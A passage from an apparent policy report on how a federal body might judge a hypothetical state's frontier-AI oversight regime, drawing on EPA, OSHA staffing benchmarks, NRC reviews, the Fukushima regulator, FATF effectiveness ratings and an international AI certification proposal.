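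The paper's abstract, however, says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, which omits the Korean provision in the paper's own findings. Legal authority is easier to verify than most elements of a safety regime, but careful readers can still classify the same statutes differently. An approval body would benefit from requiring citations, as EPA does.

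Twenty-three of the provisions create safety institutes, standards programmes, testing toolkits and other forms of what Schwab and colleagues call evaluation architecture, but do not require any evaluation. A country could fill its application with such provisions and look well prepared. The UK's AI Security Institute tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities only if the company chooses to submit it, and cannot compel the company to change the model because of the results. Of the 11 jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

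The paper also counts nine dedicated AI regulators and finds that five lack enforcement powers. The five are the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes. A research institute can do useful work without such powers, but their absence becomes a defect when a government presents the institute as its overseer and asks an approval body to rely on it.

The 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents have similar gaps. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. A reviewer can find such omissions in an afternoon, and they matter because an overseer will struggle to enforce a duty that lacks a deadline or a penalty.

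Legal text can also understate an overseer's power. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though it is not legally binding. A reviewer who insisted on binding law might therefore reject a regime whose guidance companies follow. I think that risk is worth taking for frontier AI, because informal pressure works best on companies that need a ministry's continuing goodwill, and a foreign developer may not need it. Informal pressure is also least reliable when a developer has the most to lose by obeying.

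Schwab and colleagues record bodies' formal powers, but not whether the bodies have the staff or money to use them or whether companies comply. Their sample also excludes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The mapping therefore supports the narrow conclusion that an evaluation body's existence is poor evidence that it has authority over developers.

### State A's missing power to test

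State A has four testers, but no developer has to give them access to a model. A reviewer who looked only at staffing would still count the testers in the state's favour.

State A would fail under a rule like the one for water permits, because nearly everything its office knows about an unreleased model comes from the company that wants to release it. The office can demand the company's internal test results, which helps if the company ran good tests and kept honest records. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, even honest records will indicate that the model is safe.

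State A could argue that its yearly audits supply the missing check. The approval body should accept this defence if the law requires auditors to test models and send their results directly to the office, because the state needs independent evidence and it matters less who collects it. But a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois would not provide that evidence, and it would come too late for many releases.

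The state could also point out that its staff need no special power to buy access to a released model and test it as any other customer could. But they could test the model only after release and with its safeguards on, and the developer could close their account.

Neither defence is good enough under State A's present law. A short amendment would fix this by letting the office or its contractors test models before release and obtain the access this requires. The amendment should also impose a duty to protect what the testers learn. The approval body should also ask for a power to halt a release, because a fine does not stop one. Until the legislature has acted, a promise from the governor should not count as legal authority, just as EPA does not count a bill.

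The approval body can approve part of the application in the meantime. EPA can authorise a state to run some components of the water programme and keep the rest, such as permits for federal facilities. A federal body could likewise let State A handle documents and incident reports while testing the models itself. This would work only if Congress had given the federal body the power and staff to test. Otherwise, partial approval would leave the six developers' models without any independent tests, and the approval body would have to say so publicly.

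## Staff, money and independence

Even if State A's legislature passes the amendment allowing its four testers to examine models before release, the testers may be too few, not skilled enough, or unable to get computers powerful enough to run the models. Institutional capability covers all of this and has five parts. In each part, a reviewer can count some things from records but has to interview people or watch them work to judge the rest.

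| Part | What a reviewer can count | What takes interviews or observed work |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Posts, people in post, vacancies, turnover | Whether testers spend their time on testing |
| Competence | Qualifications, experience, completed training | Whether testers find a dangerous capability when a model has one |
| Funds | The budget, its sources, how many years it covers | Whether the office skips tests because of their cost |
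| Equipment and secure access | Computing capacity, secure rooms, security clearances | Whether testers get the access they ask for in time |
| Independence | Rules on appointment, dismissal, shareholdings and later jobs | Whether staff soften findings to please a developer or a governor |

An office has to be independent of both developers and politicians. It leans towards developers if its staff hope to work for them, or if only developers can explain the models to it. It leans towards politicians if a governor can dismiss its head or cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. Protecting the office from one group can make it more dependent on the other. If State A paid for its office with fees from developers, the legislature would no longer need to vote on the office's funding each year, but the office's income would come from the six companies it oversees.

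Governments find capability harder to provide than law, as ICAO's lower scores for qualified personnel than for legislation suggest.

### OSHA's staffing benchmarks

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires states with their own plans to have adequate funds and the "qualified personnel necessary" to enforce their standards, but it gives no numbers. At first, OSHA asked a state only to match what the federal government would have provided there. To set that level, the agency worked out how many inspectors it could employ if it gave the states no money, then divided them among the states by the size of each state's workforce.

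The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, sued, arguing that this federal effort was too small. The head of OSHA had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the agency was deliberately holding down its staff until it knew how many states would take part. A state could therefore pass by matching a staffing level that OSHA had kept low.

The unions won in part in the D.C. Circuit's *AFL-CIO v. Marshall* (1978). The judges objected that OSHA would approve a state plan if it was marginally better than the federal effort, however poor that effort was. By OSHA's own estimates, only five of 21 states had as many inspectors as an ideally effective programme would need, and in the states without plans the federal government supplied 23% of the ideal number. The court let OSHA keep the federal level as an interim benchmark, but only as part of a definite plan to reach fully effective enforcement in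 the foreseeable future. It upheld the rules on inspectors' qualifications and left the existing approvals in force.

Judge MacKinnon, who agreed with the result, thought it odd to require a state to provide substantially more than the federal government would in its place. He had a point, because refusing a state that does better than the federal alternative leaves workers with less protection. But in AI the comparison could become meaningless, because if the federal government had no testers of its own, State A would pass with a single tester.

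In 1980, OSHA sent the court its benchmarks for fully effective enforcement. California needed 334 safety inspectors and 471 health inspectors, and according to OSHA (1995), Michigan needed 141 and 225. States with better data could ask for a revision. Michigan's benchmark fell to 56 and 45 (Code of Federal Regulations, 1995). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance staffing benchmarks* describes a proposed increase for North Carolina, from 50 and 27 to 64 and 50, after the state reviewed local conditions and inspection data again.

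California's proposed revision was the most drastic, from 805 inspectors in total to 198. OSHA's *California State Plan* (1994), the notice that put the proposal out for comment, explains the calculation. A safety inspection took 14 hours on average, and an inspector had 1,440 hours a year for inspections. For any group of workplaces:

Inspectors needed = (inspections per year × hours per inspection) ÷ 1,440

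One safety inspector could therefore do about 103 inspections a year. A health inspection took 30.5 hours, so a health inspector could do about 47 a year. Under the plan, safety inspectors would make visits every two years to manufacturers that had more than ten employees and were in industries with above-average injury rates. Health inspectors would visit manufacturers in the 150 industries with the greatest health hazards every three years. California then added time for complaints, accidents, follow-up visits, and mobile and public worksites.

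The hours each visit takes come from records, but somebody has to choose how often inspectors visit. Sending safety inspectors every year instead of every two years would double the number needed for that work. An approval body that publishes a staffing number should also publish the visit frequency it assumed, since most of the disagreement will be about that frequency.

#### Posts and people

A state must meet its staffing benchmark before OSHA can consider its plan for final approval. But the benchmark is based on allocated posts, so a state can meet it while some of those posts are vacant.

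A reviewer who looks only at an agency's number of posts can miss vacancies, budget cuts and problems with enforcement. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had a vacancy rate of 23% in November 2024, according to OSHA's *Appendix D* (2025), down from 35% in the previous year's federal evaluation. The California State Auditor put the rate at 32% for the fiscal year 2023–24. The auditor found that Cal/OSHA's fines were sometimes lower than the violations may have warranted, and named staff shortages and poor procedures as root causes of many of the agency's problems. The trade magazine ISHN reported 95 vacant inspector posts at the end of January 2026, in a year when the state had cut the enforcement budget by $16 million.

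A programme with vacancies may still perform well. A hiring freeze kept Washington State from filling its vacancies, but OSHA's *Washington FY 2024 Follow up FAME Report* (2025) credits it with a high level of performance. The state had 2.7 workplace deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 nationally. One year's death rate is weak evidence of how well inspectors do their jobs, because it also depends on the state's mix of industries. But it gives a reviewer reason to find out what the remaining staff achieve before refusing approval over vacancies.

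### Watching inspectors at work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this in its Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP), which reviews Agreement States (states that license users of radioactive materials). A team reviews each state roughly every four years. The team normally includes staff from other Agreement States as well as the Commission.

The team rates every state on five common indicators:

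- technical staffing and training
- whether the state carries out its inspections on schedule
- the technical quality of inspections
- the technical quality of licensing decisions
- how well the state handles incidents and allegations

It adds other indicators where they apply, such as one on the state's legislation and regulations. Each indicator gets one of three ratings: satisfactory, satisfactory but needs improvement, or unsatisfactory. A board of senior managers then makes the findings on adequacy and compatibility.

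IMPEP sets no minimum number of staff. Under the staffing indicator, reviewers look at how long vacancies last, how many people leave, how the state trains their replacements, and whether it has a reasonable balance between licensing and inspection staff. To judge the quality of the work, they read a sample of licences and inspection reports and accompany state inspectors on visits to hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive material. On these visits they can see whether an inspector takes independent measurements or accepts the site's records.

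Inspectors will probably take more care when they know a reviewer is watching. The sampled files help to correct for this, because staff wrote them when nobody was watching. If the files differ greatly from the observed inspections, reviewers learn something about the state's normal work.

After a poor review, the Commission can monitor a state more closely or put it on probation without ending the agreement. The state keeps its powers while it makes corrections. The Commission put Georgia on probation in 2013, after a 2012 review found serious weaknesses.

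An approval body would need to adapt IMPEP somewhat before using it on State A. The state's testers have only just gained the power to test unreleased models, so they have no past files for reviewers to sample. Reviewers could instead give the testers a model whose dangerous capabilities the reviewers already know, and see what the testers find. Laboratories that analyse drinking water are checked in a similar way, using samples of known composition. The exercise would take a few weeks and would be a better measure of the testers' competence than their degrees.

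### The 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator

Independence is harder to observe than competence, as a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) illustrates. In June 2007 the Japanese government invited a team of foreign experts to compare its nuclear regulation with the IAEA's safety standards. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

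The team noticed this arrangement and concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the part of the ministry responsible for energy policy. It suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. It also recommended clarifying how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote safety guides. Overall, it judged that Japan had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety.

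In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 a commission of inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the regulators lacked expertise and had not been independent of the companies or of the ministries that promoted nuclear energy. It also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006, a year before the IAEA's visit, that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

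The IAEA team spent about a week with a regulator that had asked for the review, while the parliamentary commission interviewed more than 1,100 people, held over 900 hours of hearings and interviews, and knew what had gone wrong. Nobody can tell whether a stricter review in 2007 would have led TEPCO to protect the plant. Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in September 2012, and the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident listed independence and technical competence among the requirements for an effective regulator.

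In 2007, public records showed that NISA sat inside the ministry, which was a reason to doubt its independence. The interviews raised no such doubt, and the visitors accepted that NISA worked independently in practice. An approval body should therefore set separate requirements for independence in law and independence in practice. If State A's office sat inside an agency whose task was to attract AI companies, assurances from its staff should not make up for that.

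Interviews are still useful, because even a well-protected office can be timid. Reviewers could ask what happened the last time a developer objected to a finding, and whether anyone outside the office changed the result. They should ask former staff and developers as well as the office's head, and compare the answers with the files.

### Scoring AI regulation from public documents

Two frameworks published in 2026 include institutional capability in their assessments of national AI regulation, and both rely on public documents.

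Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose 25 criteria, each divided into smaller items that an evaluator scores from 1 to 5. One criterion covers institutional capacity. Its four items are a dedicated oversight body, the body's independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and coordination between agencies. Another criterion covers whether the policy takes account of the money, people and technology that it needs. For resources and expertise, the levels are roughly these:

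1. The documents don't mention them.
2. The documents acknowledge the need but commit nothing.
3. They allocate some resources, but too little for the body's mandate.
4. They provide dedicated funding or a significant budget, and require technical, ethical and legal expertise.
5. They guarantee substantial long-term funding, require specific high-level expertise, and include plans to recruit, keep and train staff.

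An evaluator must cite a provision for every score. If the evaluator searches and cannot tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This is fairer than scoring it 1, because a country that publishes little may still have a well-funded regulator.

An approval body would learn almost nothing about capability from the overall score. Resources and expertise make up only 1/120 of it under the default weights, so a country that rose from the lowest level to the highest on them would gain about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the separate results. They have not yet applied the framework to any country's complete set of policies, so nobody knows how often two evaluators would agree.

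The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives results for 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, drawing mainly on laws, official announcements and membership lists. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. The report treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

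The indicator closest to institutional capability covers a permanent governance body or post, rules for the government's own use of AI, a dedicated budget, a register of government AI systems, training for civil servants, and audits with evidence of corrections. Only seven of the 24 countries reached tier S or A. Even that may overstate their capability, because a country can reach tier A with a permanent post, binding rules for government use and a public register, but no dedicated budget. The indicator also doesn't measure how many staff can test a model.

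Fewer than 40% of the countries reached S or A on a separate indicator for testing. To reach S, a country needs published results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluations of whole systems, and arrangements for assessing safety before deployment. But any domestic institution's results can count, and the listed sources include companies' own model documentation. A country could therefore earn credit for tests its developers ran on their own models, even if its government employed nobody able to repeat them.

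The two frameworks also treat missing information differently. In the World Internet Conference assessment, "No" means that researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the listed sources, and the report warns that the arrangement may still exist. An approval body can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the applicant to supply payroll records, vacancy lists and contracts for computing time. EPA already requires a state to describe its staff and budget.

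Even a complete set of documents would omit most of the right-hand column of the table at the start of this section. State A could score well by publishing a $5 million budget, a headcount of 12 and a list of required qualifications. But an evaluator couldn't judge whether those resources matched the office's mandate without knowing how much testing the office had to do.

### State A's testers

Suppose a proper test of one release takes two testers four weeks, and each tester works 46 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness.

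- Work to do: 24 releases × 2 testers × 4 weeks = 192 person-weeks
- Staff available: 4 testers × 46 weeks = 184 person-weeks

State A is eight person-weeks short, the amount of work one release requires. An approval body could reasonably approve the regime on condition that the state hires a contractor to cover the shortfall.

Then one tester resigns. The remaining three supply 138 person-weeks, enough to test 17 of the 24 releases, which leaves seven untested. The shortfall is probably larger. If a test needs two people working together, three testers can form only one pair at a time, and one pair can finish at most 13 tests in 52 weeks, leaving 11 releases untested. A reviewer who visited in March would have recommended approval with a small condition, but one who visited in May, after the resignation, would have found that the office could fail to test nearly half the releases.

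The approval body should therefore ask how many people the office could lose before it started to miss releases. A fifth tester would not quite be enough, because losing one of the five for a full year would bring State A back to 184 person-weeks. With six testers, it could lose one and still have 230. If a tester costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, two more would take a tenth of the office's budget. The office may not be able to hire them, though, because the six developers recruit the same people and can pay more.

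The yearly totals also assume that developers spread their releases evenly. Four testers can examine two models at once. If all six developers finished a model in the same month, the last two models would wait eight weeks for testing to begin, and the developers would press the office to hurry.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a test takes four weeks. If a test took three weeks, State A would need 144 person-weeks and have 40 to spare. If a test took five weeks, four testers could cover 18 releases. OSHA could base its 14-hour figure on thousands of past inspections, but State A has no such records yet. The approval body could accept a reasoned estimate at first and recalculate after a year of tests.

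### Small states and inexperienced reviewers

Fixed staffing requirements can be too heavy for small states. OSHA met this problem early, when its first formula gave states such as Alaska and Vermont one or two inspectors and the agency set a minimum of four. Later benchmarks were based on each state's workload. Wyoming's benchmark was six safety inspectors and two health inspectors (Code of Federal Regulations, 1985), which is manageable for a state with few workplaces.

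A workload formula would not help a small state with AI as it does with workplace safety. A state of 600,000 people overseeing the same six developers as California would face the same 24 releases. It would also need six testers, with far fewer taxpayers to pay for them, so the objection is stronger for AI. But a model is no safer when a small state oversees it, and halving the requirement for small states would leave half the releases untested.

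States could share the testing instead. If ten states each tested all 24 releases, they would need a combined 1,920 person-weeks a year. One laboratory could test each release once, using 192 person-weeks a year, and send the results to all ten states. Each state would still decide whether to order a correction or impose a penalty. The laboratory could be a joint state body, a private verifier whose competence had been checked, or a national institute such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

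In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, which is well over ten times the budget of State A's whole office. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The institute had then existed for about two years. State A proposes to test 24 systems in one year with four people. The comparison is rough, since the institute also does research and one report may not cover all its tests, but it suggests that State A's tests would be much shallower or that four weeks is optimistic.

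Several countries' institutes also belong to an international network that has run joint tests, but occasional cooperation is not enough for approval. A state that relies on a shared laboratory should show the approval body an agreement that entitles it to the results before a model's release, and at least one or two of its own staff should be able to question those results. It should also have a plan in case it loses the laboratory. If Congress cut CAISI's budget, or an administration told CAISI to stop testing a favoured company's models, every state that relied on it would lose its tests at once.

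The approval body may also lack the expertise to judge the applicant. A federal agency that has never tested a frontier model cannot tell whether State A's testers are good, and would be tempted to count posts and qualifications instead because it is able to count them. IMPEP uses reviewers from other states to address this problem. An AI approval body could do the same, and it would need far fewer experts than the states do, since watching two or three tests takes much less work than running 24 tests.

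The approval body might struggle to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Pooled testing makes this harder because the laboratory that tests models for the states is also the obvious place to find reviewers, who would then be judging their own work. Reviewers from a foreign institute could fill the gap, unless the need to protect developers' secrets ruled them out. If the approval body can find nobody suitable, it should limit its finding to the staff, money and legal protections it could check, and state publicly that it has not assessed the testers' competence.

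## Enforcement and results

Even skilled testing protects people only if the office acts on the findings. A review of enforcement can examine the office's legal power to enforce, how it has used that power, and what harm the regime has prevented.

An applicant can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an office may have the power to halt a release but never use it. An office that issues an order every week may still make no difference, because developers rewrite their documents without changing their models.

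A regime's effect on safety matters most, but reviewers can't directly measure its effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose State A oversees 48 releases in two years and none causes a catastrophe. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n. State A's record is therefore compatible with a risk of about 3/48, or 6%, per release, which is too high to accept. Reviewers have to rely on the enforcement record and on smaller results, such as whether developers fixed dangerous faults before release.

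### Counting fines

The number of fines is the easiest part of the record to obtain, but both low and high counts can mislead. If State A's office fined nobody last year, its developers may have obeyed the law, or the office may have missed their violations. If it imposed 20 fines, it may be vigilant, or its fines may be too small to deter anyone. It may also be fining developers for late paperwork because a late report is easier to prove than a badly run test. Ten fines of $10,000 for late reports total $100,000, a tenth of the maximum for a single violation.

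With only six developers, chance also strongly affects the number of fines. Suppose breaches that deserve a fine occur at random, twice a year on average, and the office catches every one. About 14% of years would still have no fines. A reviewer who saw two fines one year and none the next could not tell from those numbers whether anything had changed.

If approval depended on the number of fines, the office would also have a reason to adjust that number. The office could raise it by pursuing trivial breaches, or lower it to suggest that developers were behaving well.

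Reviewers would learn more from a sample of case files than from a count of fines alone, which would not have revealed the possible leniency that California's auditor found at Cal/OSHA. For each case, they could check when the office learned of the problem, what it ordered, whether the developer complied, and whether any penalty matched the seriousness of the breach. The sample should include cases that the office closed without a penalty, where undue leniency is most likely.

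### The two-part evaluation of anti-money-laundering systems

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, has long judged countries' results separately from their laws. It and nine regional bodies together cover more than 200 countries and territories. Experts from several governments evaluate another country's system and give it two sets of ratings. FATF (2022) explains these ratings and reports the results up to that time.

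The first set covers technical compliance. Evaluators rate the country's laws, regulations and institutions against 40 recommendations, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. The second set covers effectiveness. Evaluators judge how far the country has achieved 11 "immediate outcomes", the main goals of a working system.

| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Outcome achieved |
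|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all, or negligibly |

FATF treats the top two levels on each scale as satisfactory. "Moderate" effectiveness sounds acceptable, but it means that the country needs major improvements.

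By the end of 2021, evaluators had completed reports on 120 jurisdictions. The average shares of satisfactory ratings were as follows.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

FATF's summary describes the 76% as a share of countries, but its chart presents both figures as averages of the ratings. If they are averages, the average country satisfied about 30 of the 40 recommendations and only two or three of the 11 outcomes.

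The gap between laws and results is wide on some of the subjects closest to AI oversight. About half of the jurisdictions (52%) had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were effective at it. Just 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. FATF complains that many countries still take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without paying attention to results.

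#### Whether the gap has closed

The 2022 comparison appears to be the latest FATF has published for the whole system. Its 2023–24 annual report, which FATF (2025) presents as a record of progress, reports that 80% of jurisdictions have the required laws and institutions but includes no matching average for effectiveness. For the following year, NGM's *About the FATF* gives technical compliance as above 75% in every major area.

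Newer figures on results each cover a single subject. *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (AML Intelligence, 2025) reports that 69% of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026) reports that 16% of countries are highly effective at carrying out UN financial sanctions. These figures can't be averaged into a new total, but they don't suggest that results have caught up with laws.

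FATF has begun a new round of evaluations on a six-year cycle, with more weight on results. Countries with weaknesses will receive a list of actions to complete within three years (FATF, 2025). By February 2026, FATF had adopted new reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* keeps the new ratings in a separate table because evaluators now apply updated standards, so a change in a country's rating between rounds may reflect the new standards as well as changes in the country.

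#### Weaknesses of the effectiveness ratings

Part of the 55-point gap comes from how FATF keeps its records. The technical ratings include later upgrades, while the effectiveness ratings date from the original evaluation, so the gap was probably smaller when the evaluators visited. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of satisfactory technical ratings rose from just over 50% to 75% after countries reported their corrections. A country can pass a law and improve its technical rating within a year or two, but it must wait for another full evaluation to improve its effectiveness rating.

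Some of the outcomes also measure what officials do more than how much crime they prevent. Outcome 1 requires a country to understand its risks and coordinate its response, and 83% of FATF members were rated substantial or high on it. But on how well the private sector prevents money laundering, 97% of all assessed countries were rated moderate or low. A regulator can understand a risk and still fail to reduce it. An AI evaluation could repeat this mistake by treating a published risk strategy as a result.

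The ratings also depend on judgement. The scale does not define when "some extent" becomes "a large extent", and the evaluators come from governments that will themselves be evaluated, which may encourage leniency. FATF tries to limit inconsistency through common procedures and a review of each report before publication. Countries can also prepare for the visit. In a sample of 59, nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment in the year before the evaluators arrived, so evaluators could see the document before it had much time to change anything.

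Even so, dropping the effectiveness ratings would be worse. Without them, FATF would have reported that the system was 76% satisfactory. An AI approval body can keep the separate ratings and fix some of their defects, for instance by dating both sets to the same day and requiring evidence from well before the visit.

FATF also attaches consequences to poor results. Under the rules it described in 2022, a country could enter a special review if it was rated low on six of the 11 outcomes, even if its laws were good. The review can lead to the "grey list", which FATF uses to warn banks and investors about a country while it carries out an agreed plan. By 2022, more than 80 jurisdictions had been publicly listed, and over 60 of them had made the required changes and been removed. This suggests that listing can make governments act, although a completed plan is easier to verify than a fall in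 money laundering.

### A certificate for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar method for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, while national regulators would remain responsible for certifying companies and models. The proposal covers only civilian AI and concentrates on frontier models that could threaten public safety.

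To certify a country, the IAIO would examine whether it had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues say the assessment would "likely" also cover outcomes, and they cite FATF's 11 outcomes as the example. They do not say which outcomes an AI regime should achieve.

They sketch one possible set of standards. A certified country would license three kinds of activity:

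- developing and deploying models above a computing threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three US state laws
- running a company that trains models above a certain size
- operating a data centre above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 specialised chips

Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. The country would also make developers liable for harm.

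Trade restrictions would pressure countries to get certified. Participating countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into law to be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and countries that wanted to spare an offender would have to organise an exception. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a country with a large market left, others might follow.

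Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to punish. This would save them the cost of a full regulator, but the IAIO would then be judging its own work. It would need outside reviewers for those countries, and the proposal does not provide any.

#### Whether its assumptions hold

The proposal assumes that countries with advanced AI industries will have regulators worth certifying. In 2023, Trager and colleagues expected national regimes to appear in the coming years that combined liability with licensing or something close to it. That has happened only in part. The three US state laws do not license models, and Schwab and colleagues found binding evaluation duties on model developers only in the EU and South Korea. For now, an IAIO would have little to certify in many countries with advanced AI industries.

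It also assumes that governments can agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues make the scheme conditional on such agreement, so a failure to agree would delay the IAIO but would not show that the design is wrong. But US and EU rules still differ on which harms count as serious, and an agreement covering only the harms common to every country's law would be narrow.

The trade restrictions rest on a comparison with aviation, where a country can refuse to let an airline land. AI is harder to stop at a border. A foreign company can use a model to design a product or write its software, and the finished product may contain no trace of the model. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software need further development. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few companies make them, so the export restrictions are probably the stronger half of the plan.

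A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. If a country's hospitals and banks depend on a foreign developer's models, its government will hesitate to ban those models even if the developer's home country fails an assessment. And if the IAIO set a demanding test of outcomes, many countries could fail at first, as they did under FATF. The IAIO would then have to exclude much of the world, lower its standard or give countries time to improve. Giving them time is the most sensible option, but countries whose regimes did not yet work would then trade freely for years.

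Rival powers may refuse to be assessed. Trager and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have largely shared interests in aviation and nuclear power but partly conflicting ones in AI, and that a country might use assessments to learn about a rival's developers. Their main safeguard is to keep international inspectors away from the leading companies and leave oversight to national regulators.

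That safeguard works best for the weakest part of the assessment, checking whether a country has adopted the standards, because foreign experts can do this from published statutes. To check whether the country enforces them, the experts would need to read case files and watch tests, which would reveal some of the information that the country wants to protect. So the more the certificate depended on results, the less willing a rival would be to apply for it.

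FATF gives some reason for hope, since its members include all the G20 countries, among them the United States and China. But a country that lets foreigners examine its money-laundering controls does not risk losing a strategic technology. A more realistic start might be a certificate covering law and institutions, with results assessed only where the countries concerned accept it. The certificate should state which parts the assessors examined. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding later. This would make agreement easier but leave out the rivals whose developers worry the members most.

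None of the main official initiatives of 2025 set up a way to judge whether a country oversees its AI developers properly. In July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In August, the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel to review evidence about AI. It also created a regular dialogue for governments to discuss AI policy.

### Approving a regime with no record

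A new regime has no enforcement record to assess. Refusing approval until it has a record would keep it from ever building one, at least where federal law displaces unapproved regimes. Full approval at the start would be based mostly on promises.

OSHA avoids this choice by approving state plans in stages, as OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022) explains. A state receives initial approval if its plan meets or will meet the statutory criteria. It can then start work, but federal inspectors keep the authority to enforce the law there too. The state and OSHA sign an agreement that divides the work.

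OSHA can grant final approval after at least three years, but only if the state's actual performance is at least as effective as the federal programme in every area its plan covers. OSHA then gives up its own enforcement authority over those areas, but it must keep evaluating the state and publishes a report each year.

If the state falls short, OSHA can revoke the final approval without ending the plan. The state returns to initial approval, and federal enforcement authority resumes alongside the state's. OSHA then decides whether to restore final approval or withdraw approval of the plan, and it can do either for just part of the plan. To withdraw approval completely, it must find that the state has failed to comply substantially with the plan.

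Staged approval would suit State A. During the first stage, federal testers could examine some of the same releases as the state's testers, which would protect the public and produce evidence about the state's work. Developers would object to having two overseers when approval was supposed to leave them with one. The two offices could reduce the burden by agreeing to require one set of documents and share test results, but some duplication would remain.

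OSHA's three-year minimum may be a poor measure of experience in AI. State A would handle 72 releases in that time, but developers would by then have replaced the models it tested first. An approval body could instead require a minimum number of completed cases, including some in which a developer resisted an order. The federal government would also be wise to keep some authority in reserve after final approval, since a regime that works for this year's models may not work for the next generation.

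Conditions attached to an approval need deadlines and consequences. If State A must hire a contractor to cover its shortage of testers, the approval should set a deadline and specify what the federal office will take over if State A misses it. Otherwise the approval body has to start a new dispute over every missed condition.

### Arizona and the threat of withdrawal

Monitoring works only if a state believes it could lose its approval. OSHA gave Arizona final approval in 1985 and has since twice moved to revoke it.

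The first dispute concerned Arizona's 2012 law on fall protection for people building houses. OSHA officials spent about two years trying to persuade the state to change it. In April 2014 the governor signed a law that would repeal the weaker rule if OSHA formally rejected it. OSHA proposed revocation that August and rejected the rule in February 2015, which triggered the repeal. OSHA did not formally drop the case until 2019.

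By then OSHA had other complaints. In every yearly report since the one for fiscal year 2015, it had criticised Arizona for adopting federal standards and directives late or not at all. The state had also gone more than six years without raising its maximum penalties to the federal level. In 2021 it did not adopt an emergency federal standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19, though it was supposed to do so within 30 days. OSHA proposed revocation again in April 2022.

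Arizona replied in July with a list of corrections. OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2023) records that the state had adopted three overdue rules and tied its penalties to future federal increases. The state had also passed a law allowing emergency standards when either the state commission or OSHA found a grave danger. OSHA withdrew the proposal in February 2023.

Both times, Arizona changed its laws and kept its approval, so the threat had some effect. In the first dispute, the legislature acted before OSHA had published its proposal. The moderate penalty helped make the threat believable, because sharing enforcement with Arizona would be easier for OSHA than taking over enforcement at every private workplace in the state.

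But the threat worked slowly. Builders' employees had weaker protection for several years, and the lower penalties lasted even longer. In AI, a six-year delay could span several generations of models.

The second case also ended without settling whether Arizona was enforcing its improved rules. Before OSHA withdrew its proposal, public reports had described a fall in the state's inspections. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA says it won't revoke Arizona's State Plan status*, OSHA said it took the reports seriously and was working with the state on them, but they had not been part of its April 2022 notice. The fall was a reason to look at the case files before closing the matter, although it does not prove that enforcement got worse, because inspectors might have chosen more difficult sites. An AI approval body should draft its notices to cover performance as well as missing rules, so that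 an applicant can't end a case by fixing only its rules.

A threat to withdraw approval could be more credible in AI than in workplace safety, because a federal team of five could replace State A's testers, whereas OSHA would have to inspect workplaces all over a state. If Congress funded such a team before the first approval, State A would know that the approval body could take over within weeks. Without that team, withdrawing approval would remove the only people testing the models, so State A could expect the approval body to back down.

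### State A after two years

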